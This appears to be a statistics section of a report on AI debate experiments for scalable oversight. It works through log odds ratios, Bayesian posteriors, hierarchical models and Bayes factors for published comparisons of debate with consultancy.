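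Debate can still outperform open consultancy when neither model has to lie. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used open consultancy as its main baseline and let the second model agree or disagree with the first. Debate improved the judges' scores for telling correct answers from incorrect ones by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The judges were language models, so the result may not transfer to people.

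Another option is to give each answer its own consultant. The judge reads both cases, but neither consultant replies to the other, so any remaining advantage for debate must come from the exchange between the two sides. According to Recchia and colleagues, Arnesen and colleagues introduced this baseline, called double consultancy, in 2024 and found it the strongest they tried. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. If human judges respond the same way, much of debate's advantage over consultancy comes from having a second expert.

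All five comparisons with human judges measured debate against a single expert who is wrong half the time. Pooling them can show how much debate adds over that expert, but cannot show whether debate beats an adviser who usually tells the truth, or whether the debaters need to answer each other.

### From counts to a log odds ratio

The calculation starts from the numbers of right and wrong verdicts:

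| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | *a* | *b* |
| Consultancy | *c* | *d* |

In this notation,

log odds ratio = ln[(*a* ÷ *b*) ÷ (*c* ÷ *d*)] = ln(*ad* ÷ *bc*).

For the standard error, take one procedure first. If *n* independent judgments each have a probability *p* of being right, the observed share of right verdicts has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*. A small change in that share changes the log odds, ln[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)], by 1 ÷ [*p*(1 − *p*)] times as much. Variances grow with the square of such a factor, so the variance of the log odds is approximately

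{1 ÷ [*p*(1 − *p*)]}² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* = 1 ÷ [*np*(1 − *p*)] = 1 ÷ (*np*) + 1 ÷ [*n*(1 − *p*)].

The expected numbers of right and wrong verdicts are *np* and *n*(1 − *p*). Replacing them with the observed counts gives 1/*a* + 1/*b* for debate and 1/*c* + 1/*d* for consultancy. The variances of two independent groups add, so

standard error = √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*).

In Michael and colleagues' experiment with human debaters, judges gave 130 right and 24 wrong verdicts after debates, and 71 right and 25 wrong after consultancies:

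ln[(130 ÷ 24) ÷ (71 ÷ 25)] = ln(5.42 ÷ 2.84) = ln 1.91 = 0.65

√(1/130 + 1/24 + 1/71 + 1/25) = √0.103 = 0.32

The odds of a right verdict were 1.9 times as high with debate as with consultancy. The 95% confidence interval for the log odds ratio is 0.02 to 1.28. For judges who are right 74% of the time after a consultancy, that interval corresponds to an accuracy between just above 74% and 91% after a debate.

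Small counts add the most variance. The 49 wrong verdicts contribute 79% of it and the 201 right ones 21%, so an experiment with very accurate judges can contain many sessions and still give an imprecise log odds ratio. If a count is zero, as it would be for the two judges who were right in all 36 of their debates, the formula fails. Analysts commonly add one half to every count in that case.

### Ten points near the ceiling

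A gain of ten percentage points is a log odds ratio of 0.41 when accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, 0.54 from 70% to 80%, and 0.81 from 80% to 90%. The last gain halves the number of mistakes, while the first removes a fifth. The log odds ratio of 0.65 from Michael and colleagues' experiment would raise accuracy by about 16 points for judges who start at 50% and by under 5 points for judges who start at 90%.

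The choice of scale changes how similar the experiments look. Debate's lead over consultancy was about ten percentage points in both the COVID-19 experiment and Khan and colleagues' experiment. In log odds, the leads are 0.44 and 0.73. They differ because Khan and colleagues' judges were more accurate with consultancy than the COVID-19 judges were. Log odds suit pooling better, since adding a fixed number of percentage points could push predicted accuracy past 100%. But no scale guarantees that debate's effect stays constant as tasks get easier.

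Using log odds also assumes that 100% accuracy is attainable, which it may not be. Michael and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 92.5%. If the other 7.5% of their questions lead to a wrong verdict whatever the experts do, accuracy on the remaining questions would be 91% with debate and 80% with consultancy, and the log odds ratio would be 0.96 rather than 0.65. Because the ceiling is uncertain, 0.65 is safer to pool, but it may understate how much debate helped on the questions that judges could get right.

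### A gain in one group and none in the other

A significant gain with debate and no significant gain with consultancy do not show that the two differ significantly. Carro and colleagues' p-value of 0.028 for debate is already corrected for the number of tests in the paper; uncorrected, it would be about 0.003. Even a p-value that small would not establish that the groups differ.

For example, only one of their three debate groups improved significantly before any discussion. This doesn't show that debate worked in that group and failed in the other two, because all three had received the same treatment up to that point.

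A direct comparison uses the final verdicts, 53 right out of 92 with debate and 39 out of 80 with consultancy. The results by prior belief confirm these counts: 33 judges with a true general belief and 20 with a false one were right after a debate, compared with 28 and 11 after a consultancy. The comparison gives

ln[(53 ÷ 39) ÷ (39 ÷ 41)] = 0.36

√(1/53 + 1/39 + 1/39 + 1/41) = 0.31

The 95% interval runs from −0.25 to 0.96, so these final verdicts are compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or a modest harm.

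This calculation ignores the debate group's lower initial accuracy. If both groups had started at 50% accuracy and switched at the observed rates, the log odds ratio would be 0.56, with a standard error of 0.28, which is just significant. The adjusted figure is probably closer to the effect of debate in this experiment. However, the unadjusted figure is calculated in the same way as those for the other experiments, and an analyst who chooses an adjustment after seeing the results can too easily choose one that gives the answer they want.

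### Five estimates against consultancy

The effects and standard errors in the table are this report's own calculations from the published counts and percentages. Positive effects favour debate. The standard errors are naive, meaning that they are calculated as if every judgment were independent. This makes them too small for experiments in which the same people judged repeatedly, which is every experiment except Carro and colleagues'.

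Two rows need particular care. The standard error for Khan and colleagues assumes that judgments were spread evenly over the procedures, which gives 380 to 480 judgments each for debate and consultancy when the static and interactive versions are combined. In the COVID-19 row, the effect falls from 0.44 to 0.32 if the judges selected for the debates would have scored 63% with consultancy, and the standard error does not include this uncertainty.

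| Comparison | Right with debate | Right with consultancy | Gap in points | Log odds ratio | Naive standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | 130 of 154 | 71 of 96 | +10 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.02 to 1.28 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 68 of 87 | 61 of 76 | −2 | −0.13 | 0.39 | −0.89 to 0.63 |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | 88% | 78% | +10 | 0.73 | about 0.19 | about 0.35 to 1.10 |
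| COVID-19 experiment, GPT-4o | 314 of 448 | 269 of 448 | +10 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.17 to 0.72 |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | 53 of 92 | 39 of 80 | +9 | 0.36 | 0.31 | −0.25 to 0.96 |

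## The posterior from one experiment

This section works through the human-expert comparison, one of the five with consultancy, because its counts are known and its result is only just significant. Judges were right in 130 of 154 debates and 71 of 96 consultancies. Michael and colleagues did not analyse these counts with Bayesian methods, so the posteriors below are new calculations.

### Two accuracies and their difference

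The simplest analysis treats the accuracy under each procedure as an unknown number *p* between 0 and 1. The **beta distribution** is a convenient prior for *p*. Beta(*a*, *b*) has a density proportional to *p*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1) and a mean of *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). Beta(1, 1) is flat, so it treats every accuracy as equally plausible.

The likelihood of 130 right and 24 wrong verdicts is proportional to *p*^130 × (1 − *p*)^24. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood adds the exponents, so the posterior is another beta distribution:

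debate: Beta(1 + 130, 1 + 24) = Beta(131, 25), with a mean of 131 ÷ 156 = 84.0%

consultancy: Beta(1 + 71, 1 + 25) = Beta(72, 26), with a mean of 72 ÷ 98 = 73.5%

The variance of a beta distribution is *ab* ÷ [(*a* + *b*)² × (*a* + *b* + 1)]. Its square root gives standard deviations of 2.9 points for debate and 4.4 points for consultancy. Debate's accuracy minus consultancy's has a mean of 10.5 points and a standard deviation of √(2.9² + 4.4²) = 5.3 points. The 95% credible interval for this difference is about 0 to 21 points, and the probability that debate is better is about 98%.

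Simulation can produce the same figures without the variance formula. Bowyer and colleagues recommend drawing 2,000 random accuracies from each posterior and subtracting one set from the other. The share of differences above zero is the probability of a benefit, and the middle 95% form the credible interval. The same draws give an interval for the odds ratio or any other measure.

Comparing the two accuracies by their separate intervals would be misleading. The 95% intervals, 78% to 89% for debate and 64% to 82% for consultancy, overlap. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian method for scoring language models, advises declaring a difference only when such intervals do not overlap. Under that rule, we would declare no difference here, despite the 98% probability that debate is better. The rule is too strict because the ranking would be wrong only if debate's accuracy were well below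 its most likely value and consultancy's were well above its own.

With flat priors, the credible interval is almost the same as the confidence interval for these data, but flat priors are not neutral about the difference. Before any data, they give a 12.5% probability that debate is more than 50 points better than consultancy, and the same probability that it is more than 50 points worse. A more realistic prior for each procedure is Beta(30, 10), which is equivalent to 40 earlier judgments, 30 of them right. It puts each accuracy at about 75%, give or take 13 points. The average difference then falls to 8 points, the credible interval becomes −1 to 17, and the probability of a benefit is 96%.

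### A prior on the effect

The same stories and judges would make both consultancy and debate easy or both hard, so learning how well judges do with one should tell us something about how well they do with the other. Separate priors for the two accuracies ignore this connection. A prior on the log odds ratio avoids the problem because it describes only how far apart the two accuracies are.

A normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 puts 95% of its probability between −0.98 and 0.98. For judges who are right 74% of the time after a consultancy, that range corresponds to an accuracy of 52% to 88% after a debate. Large benefits and large harms are therefore possible under this prior, but unlikely.

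The observed log odds ratio is 0.646, with a standard error of 0.322. The prior shrinks this estimate as in the invented example. Writing the formula with precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, shows how much the prior counts:

precision of the data = 1 ÷ 0.322² = 9.7

precision of the prior = 1 ÷ 0.5² = 4.0

posterior mean = (9.7 × 0.646 + 4.0 × 0) ÷ 13.7 = 0.46

posterior standard deviation = √(1 ÷ 13.7) = 0.27

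The 95% credible interval is 0.46 ± 1.96 × 0.27, or −0.07 to 0.99. The probability that debate is better is the share of the posterior distribution above zero, about 95%. The prior has 4.0 ÷ 9.7, or about two fifths, as much weight as the experiment.

There are too few debate experiments to say how large their effects usually are, but medical trials offer a comparison for the choice of 0.5. Van Zwet, Więcek and Gelman (2024), in *Meta-analysis with a single study*, estimated the spread of treatment effects from 18,368 trials in 1,635 published meta-analyses. They centred the distribution on zero to treat positive and negative results equally. Converted to log odds, it has a scale of roughly 0.6 and allows more very large effects than a normal curve does. A standard deviation of 0.5 is therefore a little more sceptical than the medical record would suggest.

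In one of their examples, a trial has an estimated effect of 0.7 and a standard error also of 0.7. Taken at face value, the result gives an 84% probability of a positive effect. Their prior reduces the estimate to 0.24 and the probability to 72%. In simulated trials modelled on past medical trials, the significant results overstated the size of the true effect by 0.21 on average, and the prior removed almost all of this exaggeration. But shrinkage does worse when the true effect is large, so if debate helps much more than most medical treatments do, a prior of this kind will understate its benefit in a small experiment.

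The table shows how the posterior changes with the prior. The last two columns give the probability that debate raises accuracy by more than 5 or 10 points from a baseline of 74%.

| Prior on the log odds ratio | Posterior mean | 95% credible interval | Any gain | More than 5 points | More than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical: standard deviation 0.2 | 0.18 | −0.15 to 0.51 | 86% | 28% | under 1% |
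| Moderate: standard deviation 0.5 | 0.46 | −0.07 to 0.99 | 95% | 74% | 28% |
| Wide: standard deviation 1 | 0.59 | −0.02 to 1.19 | 97% | 84% | 46% |
| Flat | 0.65 | 0.02 to 1.28 | 98% | 87% | 54% |

The direction of the effect is fairly robust to the choice of prior, since even under the sceptical prior the probability that debate improves accuracy is 86%. The estimated size is more sensitive to the prior. A reader who starts out doubting that debate could change accuracy by much more than 7 or 8 points will reasonably still doubt it after 250 judgments. The table does not test the claim that debate makes no difference, which requires a Bayes factor.

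### Any gain and a useful gain

Debate takes more work than asking one expert, since it needs a second expert and a judge who reads both. A gain of half a point would hardly justify the extra work. For someone choosing a procedure, the probability that debate helps enough to be worth it is therefore more useful than the probability that it helps at all.

Suppose that the smallest worthwhile gain is 5 points. For judges who start at 74%, this means reaching 79%, which is a log odds ratio of

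ln(0.79 ÷ 0.21) − ln(0.74 ÷ 0.26) = 1.32 − 1.05 = 0.28.

Under the moderate prior, this threshold is (0.46 − 0.28) ÷ 0.27 = 0.66 standard deviations below the posterior mean, and 74% of a normal distribution lies above that point. So debate is 95% likely to help and 74% likely to help by a useful amount. Almost all of the remaining probability is on smaller effects, and the chance that debate lowers accuracy by more than 5 points is about 0.5%.

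The probability that debate helps can be much higher than the probability that it helps by at least 5 points. If a very large experiment puts the gain at 2 points with a standard deviation of half a point, the first probability is nearly 1 and the second is nearly 0. More data makes a small effect easier to detect without making it more useful.

The result also depends on the starting accuracy. At 90%, a gain of 5 points requires a log odds ratio of 0.75, instead of 0.28 at 74%, and the same posterior gives a gain that large only a 14% probability. An analyst should therefore state the starting accuracy along with the threshold, and choose both before seeing the results. The table treats 74% as known. The flat beta priors allow for uncertainty about consultancy's accuracy, and they give an 85% probability of a gain above 5 points, close to the 87% in the table's last row.

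### Judgments that come in clusters

All these calculations treat the 250 judgments as independent. But some people judge better than others, so if one verdict by a judge is right, the next is more likely to be right. Ten verdicts from one judge therefore provide less information about judges in general than one verdict from each of ten judges. Verdicts in different debates on the same question are also correlated, because the debates share the question's difficulty, its quotable passages and any mistake in the answer key.

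The **design effect** measures the loss. Suppose that each judge gives *m* verdicts, each with variance σ², and that any two verdicts by the same judge have a correlation of ρ. The variance of a judge's average verdict combines *m* variances with *m*(*m* − 1) covariances of ρσ² each:

[*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ²] ÷ *m*² = (σ² ÷ *m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance that independent verdicts would have, and the second is the design effect. The effective sample size is the number of judgments divided by the design effect.

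If the 19 participants had shared the work evenly, each would have judged about eight debates and five consultancies. With a correlation of 0.1, the design effects are

debate: 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7, so that 154 judgments are worth about 91

consultancy: 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4, so that 96 judgments are worth about 69

A weak correlation between verdicts raises the standard error of the log odds ratio from 0.32 to 0.40. Under the moderate prior, the posterior mean falls to 0.39, the probability of any gain to 90% and the probability of a useful gain to 64%. The standard error would rise further if the work were divided unevenly among the judges.

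Correlation between verdicts on the same question is a smaller problem in this experiment. Each question had on average 1.45 debates and 1.57 consultancies, so even a correlation of 0.3 would give design effects below 1.2. Michael and colleagues found that verdicts on the same question or story varied almost as much as verdicts overall, although with so few repeats their check could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

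The simple formula overstates the uncertainty in one respect, because it treats debate and consultancy as if different people had judged them. When the same person judges both, that person's general ability raises accuracy under both procedures and largely cancels out of the comparison. Some judges may still gain more from debate than others, and separating this variation from general ability requires a model.

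### A model with judges and questions

A **hierarchical model** gives each judge and each question its own effect and estimates how much these effects vary. For right-or-wrong verdicts, it can take this form:

log odds of a right verdict = α + β*D* + *u*(judge) + *v*(judge) × *D* + *w*(question)

Here *D* is ½ for a debate and −½ for a consultancy, so β is the log odds ratio between the two for a typical judge and question. α is the average level of accuracy. Each judge has a general ability *u* and a personal deviation *v* from the average benefit of debate, while *w* is positive for easy questions and negative for hard ones. The model assumes that *u*, *v* and *w* are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviations σ*u*, σ*v* and σ*w*.

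These standard deviations determine how much weight the model gives each judge's own record. Estimating each judge separately would put the accuracy of the two judges with perfect records in debates at 100%. The hierarchical model uses the other judges' records to estimate how unusual a perfect record would be, and moves the estimates for these two towards the average. The fewer verdicts a judge has given, the more that judge's estimate depends on the other judges' verdicts.

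A Bayesian version needs a prior for every unknown. The moderate prior from above still works for β. For α, a normal prior with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 puts typical accuracy between about 28% and 95%. The three standard deviations cannot be negative, so a common choice is a half-normal prior, the positive half of a bell curve. With a scale of 0.5, it puts 95% of the probability below about 1. If a procedure has 74% accuracy and σ*u* is 0.5, a judge one standard deviation below average is right 63% of the time, and one who is one standard deviation above average is right 82% of the time.

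The posterior of such a model has no simple formula, so software draws thousands of samples from it, each containing a value for every unknown. For each sample, the analyst can calculate every judge's accuracy under both procedures and average the differences. The averages from all the samples form a distribution for the gain in percentage points that includes the uncertainty about the starting accuracy.

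Michael and colleagues fitted a similar non-Bayesian model as a check on their main result. It also covered the sessions with GPT-4, and it included each judge's general ability and the judge's deviation under each procedure, but no question effects. The coefficient for human consultancy relative to human debate was −0.7 (p = 0.0487). The estimate in favour of debate is therefore 0.7, slightly larger than the 0.65 from the raw counts.

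A coefficient of 0.7 with that p-value implies a standard error of about 0.36. Combining them with the moderate prior gives a posterior mean of 0.47, an interval from −0.10 to 1.03, and probabilities of about 95% for any gain and 74% for a useful one. These results are almost the same as before, so adjusting for judges added much less uncertainty than the design effect suggested, probably because many judges took part in both procedures.

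The estimated variances were 0.2 for general ability and a further 0.3 for judges' deviations in consultancy. On the log odds scale, these imply correlations between a judge's verdicts of about 0.06 in debates and 0.13 in consultancies, so the 0.1 assumed above was reasonable. But the corresponding variance for consultancy with GPT-4 was 2.8. Some judges may have been far better than others at detecting when the model was lying, but with only 76 sessions, a few unusual records could also produce such a high estimate.

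A judge effect cannot account for every dependence between verdicts. Participants learned the right answer after each session and met to discuss mistakes and strategies. These meetings became regular only after participants were experienced with human debates, so most of the discussion concerned consultancy and the AI sessions. Shared advice may have made different judges' verdicts more alike and probably raised accuracy in consultancy. The same people also argued in many sessions, so a strong debater could affect the verdicts of several judges. The model could include debater effects too, but the data would barely support them.

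### When a model fails to fit

Recchia and colleagues had this difficulty with only four answers from each participant. They had planned models with effects for participants and questions, along with measures of numeracy and reasoning. The models of accuracy failed to converge, meaning that the software could not find a stable solution. Some models of participants' stated probabilities produced singular fits, in which the estimated variance of some effect is zero or the data cannot separate one effect from another. They reported the full models where they could, alongside simpler ones without the participant and question effects.

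Four right-or-wrong answers reveal little about a person's ability. Standard software finds the single set of variances that best fits the data, and with so little information the best fit may be exactly zero variance between participants. The model then implausibly treats all participants as equally able, and its standard errors may be too small. Dropping the participant effects from the model makes the same assumption explicitly.

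The simpler model for accuracy has a coefficient of −0.12 (p = 0.43) next to the hypothesis that arguments for both answers would help. This coefficient appears to describe the difference between the two groups before anyone had seen an argument, not the effect of the arguments. It closely matches that starting difference. The group that was about to see arguments was slightly less accurate at first, but four points more accurate after the conversations.

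Priors on the variances help because they let a Bayesian analysis average over all plausible values, including small ones, instead of choosing one. Values that fit the data better get more weight. Suppose that 19 judges had each judged both procedures equally often. Variation between judges in the benefit of debate would then add σ*v*² ÷ 19 to the variance of β. A singular fit sets σ*v* to exactly 0 and so gives a standard error of 0.32, but the standard error would be 0.34 if σ*v* were 0.5 and almost 0.40 if it were 1.

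However, the prior on the variances now influences the result, especially when the data contain little information about them. An analyst should repeat the calculation with different scales for the half-normal prior, such as 0.25 and 1. If the probability of a useful gain changes a great deal, the experiment had too few judges, and the analyst should report this.

Other researchers who collect repeated judgments already work this way. *LearnLM* (2024), an evaluation of AI tutors in which each participant assessed several systems more than once, used hierarchical Bayesian regressions to avoid overstating its certainty. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet on five tasks. The study fitted models with and without sharing information across tasks, compared how well they predicted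 held-out data, and chose one that shared information and included participant effects. It then converted that model's predictions into the ratio of the two groups' success rates, which is easier to interpret than a coefficient.

### The case against Bayesian methods

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, September 2026) explains why evalstats, a software package for small AI evaluations, uses mainly conventional statistics. Priors can be hard for users to construct, some Bayesian intervals were wider than necessary in simulations, and many Bayesian methods need more computation. Many readers also expect p-values and confidence intervals.

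Arawjo also tested the Bayesian interval that Bowyer and colleagues recommend when two AI systems answer the same questions, which takes the pairing into account. In the simulations, a conventional interval had better worst-case coverage, produced fewer false positives and ran much faster. The Bayesian interval's performance deteriorated beyond about 125 questions.

Some of these objections carry less weight for debate experiments. Computing time hardly matters when collecting the data takes months. The beta posteriors need only addition, and a hierarchical model of 250 judgments usually runs in minutes. Intervals that are somewhat too wide are also a minor fault, and Arawjo designed evalstats to err slightly in that direction. A paper can meet readers' expectations by printing a confidence interval next to the posterior.

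Choosing priors is a more serious difficulty. Bowyer and colleagues avoid it by using flat priors, so that only the data determine the interval. That works for two accuracies, but a flat prior on the variance between judges can give far too much weight to very large differences in ability, so the analyst has to decide what differences are plausible. Conventional methods also involve some decisions of this kind. Bowyer and colleagues cite a 1969 proof by Altham that Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two proportions, is equivalent to a Bayesian analysis with extremely pessimistic priors. The simplified models of Recchia and colleagues assume zero variance between participants, which is a stronger assumption than any prior discussed here.

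Clustered data provide the best argument for the Bayesian approach. Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations with several questions about each text, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters produced intervals with the right coverage at every sample size. Even intervals with the conventional correction for clustering had the wrong coverage in small samples. The test favoured the Bayesian model because the simulated data came from the model and priors that the analysis assumed. When the team simulated data that did not match the priors, Bayesian intervals still generally covered the truth at least as often as the standard ones.

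The conventional alternative is also incomplete for this purpose. Arawjo has not yet validated evalstats's intervals for comparisons between separate groups, the design Carro and colleagues used. Arawjo also says that models with effects for people or items are hard to fit to small evaluations, recommends a Bayesian interval for ratings on a scale, and calls a fully Bayesian version of the package an exciting direction.

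The choice of approach matters little for a simple comparison of two accuracies, as the nearly identical intervals for the human experts show. The Bayesian approach is worth the extra work when the analyst wants the probability of a useful gain, or when a few judges have produced most of the data.

### A worked example from human–AI decisions

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) is a published example of such an analysis. It compares two ways to combine human and AI judgment on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. In one, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the other, the person and the AI decide separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. The paper uses ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions.

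Before giving results, the paper defines any difference within 1 percentage point of zero as too small to matter in practice. It reports that separate decisions improved accuracy by 4.45 points, with a 95% interval from 3.73 to 5.27, and that practically all of the posterior lay above the 1-point threshold. Readers can also apply a different threshold. For example, if only a gain above 5 points were worth the cost of a second person, the probability of a gain that large would be about 8%.

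A separate analysis by skill level shows why the threshold is useful. The most accurate third of people gained 1.9 points, with an interval from 0.6 to 3.2. The probability of some gain is above 99%, but Berger and colleagues put the probability of a practically significant gain at 92%.

They also describe the model in enough detail for others to fit it. The model includes effects for datasets and for the cases within them. They ran the sampling software four times from different starting points, with 10,000 draws each, and checked that the runs agreed. The data and code are public.

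A debate experiment could copy nearly all of this, with two changes. First, it would need to include effects for individual judges. The main model of Berger and colleagues has none, because it uses accuracies averaged over everyone who judged a case. Its interval therefore reflects variation between cases better than variation between people, and one of the datasets had only ten judges. Second, a debate study would need to state its prior and show the results under others. Berger and colleagues do not state their priors in their description of the methods, which probably matters little with tens of thousands of decisions. With 250 judgments, however, the probability of a useful gain is 28% under a sceptical prior and 74% under a moderate one.

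## Bayes factors for claims that debate makes no difference

A Bayes factor can test the claim that debate makes no difference, which none of these posteriors can do because their priors assign no probability to an effect of exactly zero.

### Comparing two densities at zero

Call the log odds ratio β, and let *L*(β) be the probability of the data for each value of β. The hypothesis of no effect gives the data the probability *L*(0). The alternative spreads its bets over many values according to a prior density π(β), so it gives the data the average

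*M* = ∫ *L*(β) π(β) dβ.

The Bayes factor for no effect is *L*(0) ÷ *M*. Computing *M* can be difficult, but Bayes' rule offers a way round it. Under the alternative, the posterior density at zero is

π(0 | data) = *L*(0) × π(0) ÷ *M*.

Dividing both sides by π(0) gives

Bayes factor for no effect = *L*(0) ÷ *M* = π(0 | data) ÷ π(0).

This is the **Savage–Dickey density ratio**, which Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, trace to the statistician L. J. Savage. The data favour no effect if the posterior curve is higher at zero than the prior curve, and an effect if it is lower.

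The derivation ignores the general level of accuracy, which is also unknown. *A Generalization of the Savage-Dickey Density Ratio* (2020) gives the condition for including such a quantity, which is that its prior under the hypothesis of no effect must equal its prior under the alternative once the effect is fixed at zero. Kass and Raftery warn that whether this condition holds depends on how the analyst measures the effect. Suppose accuracy has a flat prior under both debate and consultancy. Fixing the effect at zero then leaves a flat prior on the shared accuracy if the effect is a difference in percentage points, but a Beta(2, 2) prior, which favours accuracies near 50%, if it is a log odds ratio. For Michael and colleagues' GPT-4 sessions, the two versions give Bayes factors within 1% of each other. Marin and Robert (2009), in *On resolving the Savage-Dickey paradox*, trace the problem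 to the densities themselves, since changing a density at one point alters no probability. For smooth bell curves, the continuous version of the density is the natural choice.

When the estimate *b* has a normal likelihood with standard error *s*, and the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ₀, the ratio has a closed form. The prior density at zero is proportional to 1 ÷ σ₀. The posterior has mean *b*σ₀² ÷ (σ₀² + *s*²) and variance σ₀²*s*² ÷ (σ₀² + *s*²). Dividing one density by the other gives

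Bayes factor for no effect = √(1 + σ₀² ÷ *s*²) × exp{−½ × (*b* ÷ *s*)² × σ₀² ÷ (σ₀² + *s*²)}.

The square root is always greater than 1 and favors the hypothesis of no effect because that hypothesis makes the more precise prediction. The exponential lowers the Bayes factor as the estimate moves away from zero. When the estimate is exactly zero, the exponential equals 1, so the square root is the largest Bayes factor for no effect that an experiment of a given precision can give.

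In *A general approximation to nested Bayes factors with informed priors*, Bartoš and Wagenmakers (2022) give a version for priors with any mean. It needs only an estimate and its standard error, so a reader can apply it to a published result without the raw data. They checked the method on a cancer trial with about 2,500 patients and got a Bayes factor of 63.2, compared with 61.8 from a full computation. They warn that the method is less accurate in small samples.

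### Three weak results

The first case is Michael and colleagues' comparison with human experts, which was statistically significant. With a prior standard deviation of 0.5, the prior density at zero is 0.798. The posterior, with mean 0.457 and standard deviation 0.270, has a density of 0.355 there:

0.355 ÷ 0.798 = 0.44

The data favour an effect by 1 ÷ 0.44, or about 2.25 to 1.

For their GPT-4 comparison, the log odds ratio is −0.128 and the standard error 0.388:

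√(1 + 0.25 ÷ 0.150) × exp(−0.034) = 1.63 × 0.97 = 1.6

This time the data favour no effect, by 1.6 to 1.

The third case is Recchia and colleagues' experiment, which concerns a different effect, that of showing people arguments for both answers. The log odds ratio is 0.194 and the standard error 0.159:

√(1 + 0.25 ÷ 0.0254) × exp(−0.676) = 3.29 × 0.51 = 1.7

The published accuracies have only two decimal places, and that rounding alone allows anything from 1.1 to 2.3.

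Someone who started with even odds would now give a 69% probability that debate between humans has an effect, a 61% probability that debate with GPT-4 has no effect, and a 63% probability that debate had no effect in Recchia and colleagues' experiment. All three Bayes factors are between 1 and 3, a range that Kass and Raftery describe as "not worth more than a bare mention". The positive result and the two null results are about equally weak, which is hard to guess from the papers. Michael and colleagues write that they "demonstrate for the first time" that debate helps judges on a realistic task, and that they "find no difference" with GPT-4.

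The GPT-4 comparison was too small to provide strong evidence of no effect. Even if judges had been exactly as accurate under both procedures, 163 judgments would have favoured no effect by only 1.6 to 1. If judges are right 80% of the time under both procedures, the Bayes factor for no effect reaches 3 to 1 at about 400 judgments per procedure and 10 to 1 at about 5,000.

Recchia and colleagues had nearly five times as many judgments but got almost the same Bayes factor, because their estimate was further from zero. *Four reasons to prefer Bayesian analyses over significance testing* (Dienes and Mclatchie, 2017) uses real studies to show that a non-significant result from a high-powered study may provide no evidence for the null worth mentioning, while one from a low-powered study may provide substantial evidence for it.

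Repeated judgments by the same people affect the three cases differently. If a participant's answers have a correlation of 0.1, the Bayes factor for no difference in Recchia and colleagues' study rises slightly, from 1.7 to 1.8. The larger standard error means the estimate gives less support to no difference through its precision, but it also makes the four-point gap easier to attribute to chance. For the human experts, the same correlation reduces the Bayes factor for an effect from 2.25 to 1.4. That correction is probably too large, because Michael and colleagues' own model with judge effects implies a Bayes factor of 2.1.

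The other three comparisons with consultancy show how much a large Bayes factor can depend on the standard error. For Carro and colleagues' final verdicts, the Bayes factor is 1.2 in favour of no effect, which is almost no evidence either way. For the COVID-19 experiment, it is 27 in favour of an effect if every session was independent, but 4.6 with a correlation of 0.1 within judges. If the selection of judges also inflated the estimate, so that the true comparison gives 0.32 instead of 0.44, the Bayes factor falls to 1.3. For Khan and colleagues' result, the Bayes factor for an effect is between 100 and 500 with the naive standard error, but only about 3 with a correlation of 0.1, because each judge contributed some 20 verdicts per procedure. Their judges also took part in both procedures, so the right figure is probably well above 3. This is still the strongest of the five results, but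 the figures in the hundreds are not reliable enough to quote.

### How the alternative changes the answer

A Bayes factor always compares an effect of zero with a particular alternative. Kass and Raftery recommend repeating the calculation with the prior standard deviation halved and doubled. The table does this and adds two more extreme priors, one very vague and one that allows only benefits. The figures are new calculations with naive standard errors.

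| Prior on the log odds ratio | Michael and colleagues, human experts | Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | Recchia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 0.25 | 1.7 for an effect | 1.2 for no effect | 1.1 for no effect |
| Standard deviation 0.5 | 2.25 for an effect | 1.6 for no effect | 1.7 for no effect |
| Standard deviation 1 | 1.9 for an effect | 2.6 for no effect | 3.1 for no effect |
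| Standard deviation 5 | 2.1 for no effect | 12 for no effect | 15 for no effect |
| Benefits only, scale 0.5 | 4.3 for a benefit | 2.0 for no effect | 1.0, no preference |

Halving or doubling the prior's standard deviation barely changes the Bayes factor for the human experts. No normal prior centred on zero can give more than 2.3 to 1 in favour of an effect from these data. Even a prior chosen after seeing the result, with all its weight on a log odds ratio of exactly 0.65, would give only 7.5 to 1, which is much weaker evidence than a p-value of 0.04 can appear to be.

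For Recchia and colleagues, doubling the prior's standard deviation raises the Bayes factor to 3.1, just over the conventional threshold of 3. *How to choose between different Bayesian posterior indices for hypothesis testing* (2020) argues that robustness checks keep results from depending heavily on the prior, but these checks only reveal the dependence. Reporting only the 3.1 would suggest moderate evidence for no effect, while reporting only the 1.1 would suggest none.

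With a prior standard deviation of 5, even the significant result counts in favour of no effect. Half of the prior's probability is on effects that would move a judge from 74% accuracy to above 98% or below 9%, which nobody expects of debate. The alternative hypothesis puts most of its probability on outcomes that did not occur, so it predicts the observed data less well than the null does. Kass and Raftery explain that for this reason a very wide prior, chosen to be uninformative, forces the Bayes factor towards the null. *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2015) notes that in the limit of infinite variance, the Bayes factor favours the null whatever the data are. A flat prior is therefore useless for testing whether debate has an effect, even though it was harmless when estimating the effect's size.

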